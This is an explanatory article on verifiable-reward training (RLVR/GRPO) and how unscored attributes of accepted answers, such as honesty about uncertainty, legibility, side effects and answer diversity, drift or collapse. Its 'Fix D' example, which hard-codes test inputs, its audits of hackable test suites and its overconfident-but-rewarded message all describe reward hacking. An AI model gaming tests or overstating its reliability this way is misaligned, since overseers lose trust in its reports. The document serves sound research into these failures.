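# Differences among accepted answers that verifiable-reward training does not score

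## How verifiable-reward training works and what its score leaves out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each task several times. An automatic check, called the verifier, accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier is usually an answer key for mathematics problems and a suite of tests for programming tasks. In the basic method, the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts the response, so an accepted response that nobody can follow gets the same reward as a clear one. An unscored attribute is any property that differs among accepted responses that get the same reward. Unscored attributes can still change considerably during training.

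The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. It adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network trained on people's preferences scores each response, by replacing that network with a checking function. DeepSeek (2025) made the approach popular with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a required format, and deliberately did not constrain how the model reasoned. The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

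Laboratories now put a large share of their effort into this stage. Xiaomi's October technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the central paradigm for advancing large models. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, and the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes runs that kept improving over thousands of update steps. In runs that long, properties the reward does not score can change a lot.

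### One training step

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the family of algorithms to a short loop: pick prompts, have the model generate several responses to each, label the responses good or bad, and update the model on the labels. A response here is everything the model produces, including its reasoning, any edits to files and its closing message. The model being trained is the policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Writing $R(x,y)$ for the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, the quantity to maximise is the expected verdict:

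$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes between verifiers that compare a final answer with a reference (answer checkers), verifiers that run the response (execution-based checkers), and language models that act as judges.

To turn verdicts into an update, most current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The advantage of response $i$ is

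$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

In a simple example, a model has to fix a function called `median`. The function should return the middle value of a list, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length, but for even lengths it returns the lower of the two. The test suite checks that `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2.5, that `[5, 7]` gives 6 and that `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2. The model makes four attempts, of which three pass and one fails.

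- The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.75.
- The differences from the average are +0.25 for each accepted response and −0.75 for the rejected one.
- The standard deviation is $\sqrt{3 \times 1}/4 \approx 0.433$.
- The advantages are therefore about +0.577, +0.577, +0.577 and −1.732.

The optimiser then raises the log-probability of each accepted response in proportion to 0.577 and lowers that of the rejected one in proportion to 1.732. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the line that fixes the bug gets the same weight as a needless edit forty lines later or the last sentence of the closing message.

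Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for 0-or-1 rewards the whole update on a prompt simplifies to $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $\bar s_+$ is the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the accepted responses, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the rejected ones. The accepted responses enter only through their average, so no term compares one with another. If every response in a group passes, $\sigma$ is zero and the update vanishes. Unanimous groups are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight, including groups in which every answer was wrong.

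Variants of GRPO handle $\sigma$ differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, which would leave advantages of +0.25 and −0.75 in the example, and DAPO discards groups in which every response gets the same reward. With a single binary reward, the choice mostly affects how much weight hard and easy prompts get, though dividing by $\sigma$ causes a separate problem when a trainer adds a second reward. None of the variants gives two accepted responses different advantages.

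### Four fixes that pass

Suppose that the model can produce four different fixes for `median`, all of which pass the three tests.

**Fix A** averages the two middle values, and the model adds that it has not tested an empty list, which the test suite does not cover. The same code would earn the same reward if the model had instead claimed that the function now handles every list. The reward therefore does not score honesty about uncertainty, which is whether what the model conveys about its own reliability matches how reliable it is. When the model states a confidence, its calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often it is right.

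**Fix B** is also correct, but it puts the calculation in one nested expression with single-letter names. It has poor legibility, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a response or the reasoning behind it.

**Fix C** repairs the bug cleanly but also rewrites two unrelated functions in the same file. Those rewrites are side effects, meaning changes the user didn't request.

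**Fix D** leaves the bug in place. It returns 2.5 if the input is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, returns 6 if the input is `[5, 7]`, and otherwise runs the old code. This is a shortcut, a way to be accepted without solving the intended task.

If A, B and D are the three accepted attempts in the group above, each has an advantage of +0.577, and the update reinforces recognising the test inputs as strongly as it reinforces the genuine repair. If the group consists of A, B, C and D, every advantage is zero and the step doesn't discourage any of them.

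People who train coding models have run into these differences. Xiaomi states that binary test rewards do not distinguish the quality of passing solutions, and has a grading model compare passing patches on suitability of approach, precision of execution, minimality, unintended effects outside the task and consistency with the codebase. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with groups in which every attempt passes. They rank successful attempts partly by whether the fix was targeted, whether it avoided brittle or unnecessary changes and whether the model verified the result. Both lists cover side effects well but omit honesty about uncertainty, and Wu and colleagues tell their judge to look at observable debugging actions rather than writing style or confidence.

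### Splitting the policy in two

A little algebra makes the omission exact. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write $Z(x)$ for the total probability that the policy gives to accepted responses, and define the within-accepted distribution as

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

for every accepted $y$. So $Z$ is the chance of passing, and $q$ describes what a passing response is likely to look like. The probability of any particular accepted response is the product of the two. But the expected verdict is just the average of $Z$ over prompts, $J = \mathbb{E}_x[Z(x)]$, and $q$ does not appear in it.

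Here are two made-up policies for the `median` task:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct and open about the untested case | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B, correct but unreadable | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, correct with unrelated rewrites | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| D, recognises the test inputs | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Any rejected response | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $Z$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both policies have an objective value of 0.90 on this prompt. A passing response is the honest repair about 67% of the time (0.60/0.90) under Policy 1, but less than 6% of the time under Policy 2. A training curve of pass rates would show no difference between the two policies.

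Maximizing the score would not distinguish among accepted responses either. Lochab and colleagues prove that any policy that puts all its probability on accepted responses reaches the maximum, $J = 1$, however it divides that probability. For example, a policy that always produces the same accepted response is as optimal as one that spreads its probability evenly over all of them.

Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of the same probability $Z$. The function is $Z$ itself for the basic policy-gradient method, close to $\log Z$ for a method that trains only on accepted samples, and close to the arcsine of $\sqrt{Z}$ for GRPO. Switching between these algorithms changes how prompts are weighted against one another, but does not bring $q$ into the objective.

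There is one common ingredient that does involve $q$. Many recipes subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before RLVR. The penalty splits into a part that depends on how far the pass rate has moved and parts that depend on how far the make-up of accepted and of rejected responses has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(Z \,\|\, Z_{\text{ref}}) + Z\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}) + (1-Z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, \bar q_{\text{ref}})$$

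where $\mathrm{KL}(Z \,\|\, Z_{\text{ref}})$ compares the two pass-or-fail distributions and $\bar q$ is the distribution over rejected responses. So a change in $q$ does cost something. But the penalty favours whatever mixture the reference policy had, good or bad, and in practice it can be weak. DeepSeek set its coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the anchor moved along with the model. Lochab and colleagues set it to zero in their analysis and experiments. In *Tulu 3*, whose objective includes the penalty, runs that ended up further from their starting point typically had lower average scores across the full set of benchmarks, which suggests that the distance is worth watching.

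The expected verdict does not depend on $q$, but training can still change $q$. The optimiser can only change the model's parameters, which all responses share, so a change that raises $Z$ will usually shift $q$ as well. Small initial differences between accepted responses can also grow through sampling alone. Drift is a change in an unscored attribute over training, measured against the model before training.

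### Accepted and intended

Fixes B and D both pass, but for different reasons. Fix B is right. It returns correct medians, which is what the verifier tests, and the objection to it concerns something the verifier does not test. Fix D is wrong and passes because the test suite has a gap. Gupta and Joshi make this difference precise by separating the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits. A false positive is a response for which the intended reward is 0 and the emitted reward is 1. Fix D is therefore a false positive, while Fix B is a true positive on any ordinary reading of the task.

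D and B need different remedies. Adding a test that `[2, 4, 6, 8]` gives 5 would make the verifier reject D and so remove it from $Z$. No test of inputs and outputs can reject B, because B returns the same outputs as A, so legibility needs a separate measure. Without the added test, training reinforces D as much as A, because GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

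The size of the gaps depends on the verifier. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that almost everything these checkers accept is right, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. Test suites are more often too lenient. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an earlier audit of 877 patches from three systems that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Running every test the projects' developers had written showed that 68 of the patches, about 8%, were functionally incorrect.

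That count covers only what three systems happened to submit. A deliberate search finds more incorrect patches that pass. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed on 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. The attacker's results are probably more relevant to training than the count, since a policy under optimisation pressure also searches, though it is not looking specifically for wrong patches and may never find the ones an attacker does.

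*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a task as hackable if some patch passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. To find such patches, the auditors first set aside those whose text matches the reference. A language model then writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the auditors compare each patch's results with those of the reference. Fix D would fail this comparison on the first even-length list that isn't in the tests.

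A patch can behave differently from the reference fix without being wrong, however. In the audit of 877 patches, automatically generated comparison tests flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' own tests had missed. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Sometimes the issue does not specify what should happen on the input in question, and sometimes the reference fix has introduced a behaviour by accident.

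Whether a flaw is poor manner or a gap in the verifier depends on what the designer intended to reward. Gupta and Joshi note that a designer who wants to reward sound reasoning has to count a right answer with faulty steps behind it as a false positive, even though the verifier graded the answer itself correctly. Fix C is also a borderline case. It is a correct fix with an untidy side effect if its rewrites leave the two other functions working as before. But if one of the rewrites breaks a function that the test suite never calls, C has damaged the program and still earns a reward of 1.

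## Why one kind of accepted answer crowds out the others

Lochab and colleagues point out that the objective does not distinguish between policies that always pass, because all of them are equally optimal. It therefore does not restore variety to a policy that has settled on a single accepted answer, or keep an even mixture even. But models start training well short of perfect accuracy, and the updates that raise accuracy also change the mixture of accepted answers. All else being equal, these updates favour whichever accepted answer was already the most common.

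### Equal rewards, unequal updates

Suppose that a model has only three possible responses to a prompt: a terse accepted answer with probability 0.5, a careful accepted answer with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. Its pass rate $Z$ is 0.8. Each response $a$ has an adjustable score $z_a$, called a logit, and its probability is $e^{z_a}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all responses (the softmax function). The gradient of the pass rate with respect to a logit is

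$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial z_a} = \pi_a\,(R_a - Z)$$

which is the response's probability times the difference between its verdict and the average verdict. One step of size 1 along this gradient gives:

| Response | Probability | Verdict minus average | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, accepted | 0.50 | +0.2 | +0.10 | 0.531 |
| Careful, accepted | 0.30 | +0.2 | +0.06 | 0.306 |
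| Wrong | 0.20 | −0.8 | −0.16 | 0.164 |

Both accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and become more likely. But the terse answer's logit rises further, because the model produces it more often and every copy gets the same reinforcement. The terse answer's share of accepted responses rises from 62.5% to 63.4%.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for continuous gradient ascent. If $a_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the average reward, then

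$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

For two accepted answers, both advantages equal $1-Z$, so the right-hand side becomes $(1-Z)(p_i - p_j)$. In the example, the two logit changes differ by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. As long as the model still fails sometimes, the more common of two accepted answers gains on the other in expectation.

An answer can gain its initial lead by chance. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, for 300 GRPO steps. When the probabilities of the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs, and the same happened from 1.5:1.2:1. When all three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, the first output in three runs and each of the others in one. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout. A finite group of samples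 rarely contains equal numbers of each correct answer, and later updates amplify the early imbalance.

An answer can also start out more likely because there are more ways to produce it. Sinha and colleagues built a small grid in which 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. The policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness.

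### How far the drift goes

The factor $1-Z$ slows the drift as accuracy improves. A gap of 0.2 between two accepted answers moves their log-ratio at a rate of 0.04 when the pass rate is 0.8, but only 0.002 when it is 0.99. Lochab and colleagues conclude instead that the ratio diverges at an accelerating speed, because their proof holds the advantage of accepted responses fixed. In a large GRPO group that advantage is $\sqrt{(1-Z)/Z}$, which falls from 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.8 to 0.1 at 0.99. The widening gap can speed up the drift for a while, but the shrinking advantage slows it as accuracy approaches 100%.

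An idealised run nevertheless ends with a single winner. If one accepted answer starts ahead of all the others, exact gradient ascent takes both the pass rate and that answer's share of it towards 1, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) set out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. The three-answer example shows why the slowdown does not prevent this. Along the whole path, the quantity $e^{-z_{\text{careful}}} - e^{-z_{\text{terse}}}$ stays constant. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, it equals 1/0.3 − 1/0.5 = 4/3. The careful answer's weight $e^{z}$ can therefore never exceed 3/4. The terse answer's weight has no ceiling, and the pass rate approaches 100% only as that weight grows without limit. Solving for the mixture at each pass rate gives:

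| Pass rate | Terse answer's share of accepted responses |
|---|---|
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 97% |

The choice of algorithm makes little difference to this table. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that, on a single prompt, the expected updates of Dr. GRPO and MaxRL (which gives successes more weight when they are rare) point in the same direction and differ only in size, so both methods follow the same path at different speeds. In this model, collapse is complete only after infinitely long training, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable. At a pass rate of 99%, the careful answer still makes up about a fifth of accepted responses.

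Sampling further disadvantages rare answers. An answer with probability $p$ appears at least once in a group of $K$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is roughly $Kp$ when $p$ is small. In groups of eight, a 1% answer appears in about 8% of groups, and a 0.1% answer in fewer than 1%. When an answer isn't sampled, nothing raises its logit, and its probability usually falls as the logits of the sampled accepted answers rise. A rare answer can still recover if it happens to be sampled, and d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that shared parameters and regularisation also affect answers the model did not sample. Lochab and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the loss when they call it irreversible once an answer's probability is far below $1/K$. But any recovery through sampling is slow, because the expected size of a rare answer's own update is proportional to its probability.

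### The mixture that a KL penalty would keep

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the exact optimum is a known formula:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{C(x)}$$

where $C(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Before this rescaling, every accepted answer gets the same multiplier, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the ratios between accepted answers stay as they were in the reference policy. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this result in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* to separate what an objective favours from what optimisation does during training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the three answers in the example end up with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. The terse and careful answers keep their 5:3 ratio, and a smaller $\beta$ would make the wrong answer less likely without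 changing that ratio.

Some training objectives lack this property. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study a form of self-distillation in which a copy of the model is given one of the model's own correct answers as a demonstration and scores new attempts token by token. They prove that the optimum of this objective favours answers resembling the demonstrations. Since the demonstrations are mostly common answers, even a fully converged run can leave the model with a narrower range of answers than it had before training.

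The difficulty with GRPO is reaching the optimum. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty. But when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to find paths through graphs, GRPO with a KL penalty still used relatively few kinds of route. Adding a reward for taking a different route from the other samples in the group significantly increased the number. Training rarely runs to convergence, so the 5:3 ratio is better treated as a property of the objective than as a prediction of a run's result.

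### One format wins in language models

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning settles on one output format. They pretrained small models from scratch, so they knew where each format in the output came from. Two of their datasets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contained mathematical solutions written as code in different styles, and a third contained solutions in ordinary prose. They then trained the models on grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code before finishing its first pass through the problems, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. By the end of training, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

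The format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and ended up with TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the model ended up with OpenMathInstruct1, even though TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. That model finished with lower accuracy. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same three datasets as the first, ended up with prose. The two-answer rule cannot predict these outcomes by itself, because the formats differ in how often they lead to an accepted answer and because an update on one problem also affects answers to others.

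Another of their models, pretrained on TinyGSM alone, comes closer to the pure case. Zhao and colleagues tracked which quotation marks it used around docstrings, the descriptive text at the top of a function. The model began with a mixture of two styles and settled on one during training, although the choice does not affect whether the code runs correctly.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), by Nguyen, La and colleagues, examines how training on one problem affects responses to others. To first order, training on response $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of response $y'$ to problem $x'$ by the product of the learning rate, the advantage of $y$, and the dot product of the two responses' gradients. A response can therefore become less likely because of updates on other problems. In their runs on mathematics, accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the chance of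 at least one correct answer in 256 attempts had dropped below that of the untrained model. Correct solutions that the untrained model had written also became less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues report that KL penalties did not prevent this. But when Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still gave some prose answers, its 64-attempt score held steady, and its accuracy was about the same. The two results are hard to compare because a score over many attempts falls both when a model can no longer solve some problems at all and when it repeats itself on problems it can solve.

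### Measuring the mixture

ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, measures variety separately from accuracy. Its verifiers decide whether to accept a response and identify which solution mode each accepted response belongs to. A mode is a class of responses that count as the same solution. If a graph has six valid colourings, for example, each is a mode. The tasks are colouring graphs, building arithmetic expressions that reach a target, writing Python functions that return factors of given numbers, choosing sequences of algebra steps, and selecting ingredients that meet nutritional limits.

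Counting the distinct correct answers in a batch would mix up two effects, since a model that is right more often also has more chances to show variety. The benchmark's main measure is pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of accepted responses that belong to mode $c$. It equals the probability that two independently sampled accepted responses belong to different modes. For the terse and careful answers it starts at $1 - (0.625^2 + 0.375^2) \approx 0.47$, and it would be 0.5 for an even split and 0 if every accepted answer were the same. The quantity $1/(1-\text{PCMD})$ gives an effective number of modes.

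d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with three algorithms on each of the five kinds of task. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO the number was as low as 22. Because PCMD needs at least two accepted responses per problem, some of the change could come from different problems qualifying before and after training. A second evaluation addressed this for two of the tasks, with 64 new responses per problem and only problems that qualified both times. Diversity fell for all three model sizes on both tasks, in every one of the 30 training runs.

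Frontier models already concentrate their answers on a few modes. Across seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, average PCMD ranged from 0.14 to 0.32, which corresponds to fewer than 1.5 effective modes. On the harder graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical, compared with about 19% if its answers were spread evenly. More sampling helped little, as GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four modes on average, out of more than 200, in 512 attempts at each Python problem.

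These measurements don't show that RLVR caused the concentration, because they include no checkpoints from before that stage. Prompt wording also affects how varied the answers are. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both gave more varied solutions to the algebra problems when d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the order of operations. Different models tend to favour different answers. For all 21 possible pairs of models, four answers from each model covered more modes than eight answers from one of them did on average.

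### Remedies that spread probability

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), adds the missing preference to the objective:

$$L = \log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Here $u$ is the even distribution over accepted responses and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The only optimum is a policy that never fails and gives every accepted response the same probability. In the three-answer example with $\tau = 0.2$, the logits of the terse and careful answers both rise by 0.10, so the penalty cancels the drift. In general, the logit updates of two accepted answers differ by $(1-Z-\tau)(q_i-q_j)$. The penalty therefore narrows the gap between them on prompts where the failure rate is below $\tau$, but only slows its growth on harder prompts.

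In practice UCPO keeps the total advantage of the accepted responses in a group and redistributes it towards those the model finds less likely. If a group contains one terse and one careful answer, the terse answer's advantage shrinks by 5% and the careful answer's grows by 5%. Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems with this setting of $\tau$. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, in per cent:

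| Model | One attempt: GRPO | One attempt: UCPO | Best of 64: GRPO | Best of 64: UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

The smallest model's gain came with a loss of about two points in single-attempt accuracy. The advantage over the strongest competing diversity method was also small, between 0.2 and 0.8 points in the 64-attempt score. The equations in correct solutions provide more direct evidence. The fraction of equations that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem averaged 0.215 under UCPO and 0.182 under GRPO. It fell to 0.154 with a general bonus for randomness, which rewards spreading probability over wrong answers as much as over right ones.

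Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. In the example, the logit changes become 0 for the terse answer, +0.4 for the careful one and −0.4 for the wrong one, and training reaches equilibrium when the two accepted answers are equally likely. The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid hypotheses, the model trained with this method recovered 44% of the valid hypotheses in causal inference, up from 16%, and 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, up from 32%. Frequency estimates from small groups are poor, and with groups of four the causal-inference figure was only 18%.

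Inverse scaling also needs a definition of when two responses count as the same outcome, and it balances only the outcomes that this definition separates. In the grid with two goals, it kept the model going to both goals, but the model used only a few of the paths to each. If the outcome were defined as the final code, a response with an honest closing message and one with an overconfident message could count as the same outcome, and inverse scaling would not balance them.

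d'Aliberti and colleagues use a memory instead. The first time the model finds a new mode for a training prompt, their method, mode replay, stores one example of it, up to 16 per prompt. Training then regularly rehearses the stored examples with equal weight, so a mode no longer has to turn up in new samples to get reinforcement. They prove, for an idealised policy and a fixed memory, that the probability of a stored mode can never fall to zero.

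Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised average PCMD by 0.13 to 0.29 across three model sizes, and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 28 to 44 percentage points. The accuracy gains were this large partly because the runs without replay were learning so little. For the smallest model on the Python task, only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and incorrect responses, so the other groups produced no update from the reward. Storing one correct response per prompt, without balancing, achieved 58% of the diversity gain for that model. In the same setting, UCPO improved average PCMD by no more than 0.02, although d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the competing methods for their benchmark.

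Replay needs a rule for telling modes apart. With an ordinary mathematics answer key, every derivation of the right answer counts as the same mode, so the memory holds one solution per problem and there is nothing to balance. UCPO needs no such rule because it uses the probability of the whole response. That probability usually falls with length, so UCPO's formula can give a response extra weight just because it is longer.

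### Even spreading keeps bad answers too

Having several accepted answers is useful if some are later ruled out. Lochab and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an even distribution over the accepted answers retains the most probability. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the effect of withdrawing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, after the model had answered. On the graph task, models trained with replay were 20 percentage points more likely to have an answer that still worked among four correct ones. On the algebra task, the difference was almost zero.

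Both arguments assume that the accepted answers are worth keeping. In the `median` example, an even spread would give each of the four passing fixes a quarter of the accepted probability. This would improve Policy 2, which mostly recognised the test inputs, by reducing Fix D's share from 67% to 25%. But it would make Policy 1, which mostly produced the honest repair, worse by raising Fix D's share from 11% to 25% and reducing the honest repair's from 67% to 25%. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable answers if the reward does not penalise them, and d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a distinct solution may be risky or costly even when it passes.

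Replay can make the problem more persistent. If the rule for recognising modes counts Fix D and the genuine repair as different modes, the model only has to find D once. Training then replays D as often as the repair, and the guarantee that stored modes cannot vanish also applies to D.

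## How attributes that help a model pass are selected unscored

The terse answer gained on the careful one even though both always passed. For most attributes, though, responses that have the attribute pass at a different rate from responses that don't. If responses that check their arithmetic pass more often, training makes checking more common, even though the verifier doesn't score it. This effect is called selection, and it is separate from amplification, the growth of whichever accepted answer is already the most common.

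### The covariance rule

Selection is easiest to see in an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by a function of its reward and then rescales the total to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{e^{\eta R(y)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta R}]}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, analyse GRPO with an update of this form applied to individual tokens. All accepted responses get the same multiplier, so their ratios stay fixed and amplification drops out.

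Let $h(y)$ be any attribute that one can measure on a response, such as its length, or 1 if it checks the arithmetic and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the average of $h$ follows from the Price equation of evolutionary biology, which Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies to learning algorithms. The equation splits the change in a population's average trait into the covariance between the trait and relative growth, and a second term for changes in the trait within each type. A given text has a fixed length, so here the second term is zero. For small steps and 0-or-1 rewards, what remains is

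$$\Delta \bar h \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,h) = \eta\,Z(1-Z)\,(\bar h_{\text{accepted}} - \bar h_{\text{rejected}})$$

The average level of an attribute changes at a rate equal to the attribute's covariance with reward. It changes fastest on prompts that the model gets right half the time, and doesn't change on prompts that it always or never gets right. The attribute doesn't have to cause the pass. If responses that check their arithmetic also tend to be cheerful, cheerfulness becomes more common too.

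### Where selection stops

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, work out the end point of selection under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. They model a response as a choice of style $s$ followed by reasoning in that style. At the optimum, as before, each accepted response has its reference probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and each rejected one by 1, before rescaling. If the reference policy passes with probability $\mu(s)$ when it uses style $s$, the average multiplier for that style is $\mu(s)\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-\mu(s))$. Rearranging gives the style filter:

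$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\right]$$

Suppose that a model answers a problem step by step half the time and in one line the other half, and that these styles pass 60% and 30% of the time. The optimum for different penalties is:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Pass rate | Step-by-step share of all responses | Step-by-step share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
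| Before training | 45% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 69% | 57% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 62% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 66% | 67% |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 67% | 67% |

As $\beta$ goes to 0, the shares of the two styles become 2/3 and 1/3. These were already their shares among accepted answers before training, because the step-by-step style accounted for 0.30 of the 0.45. The optimum is equivalent to sampling from the old model and discarding every rejected response. A style that never passes disappears, but the style that passes half as often as the other keeps a third of the total. So on a single prompt, ideal selection changes the average response without changing the within-accepted distribution $q$.

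### Selection across prompts goes further

The filter stops at 2/3 because the pass rate within each style also rises to 100%, leaving no difference between the styles to select on. If the model can switch between styles but can't improve within them, each style's share instead follows the replicator equation, which *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives for an idealised natural policy gradient. The share grows at a rate equal to the style's average reward minus the overall average. With pass rates stuck at 60% and 30%, the step-by-step style reaches 82% after 5 units of training time and 95% after 10. Five units of the response-by-response update, which give the same result as $\beta = 0.2$, raise it only to 66%.

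Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that behave much like such a mixture. They first taught a 1-billion-parameter model to open its answers to multiple-choice questions with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", about equally often. The model answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B as Alice, and did the reverse as Bob. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels. The reward never depended on the name, and the reinforcement learning included no B questions, so it never rewarded refusing them.

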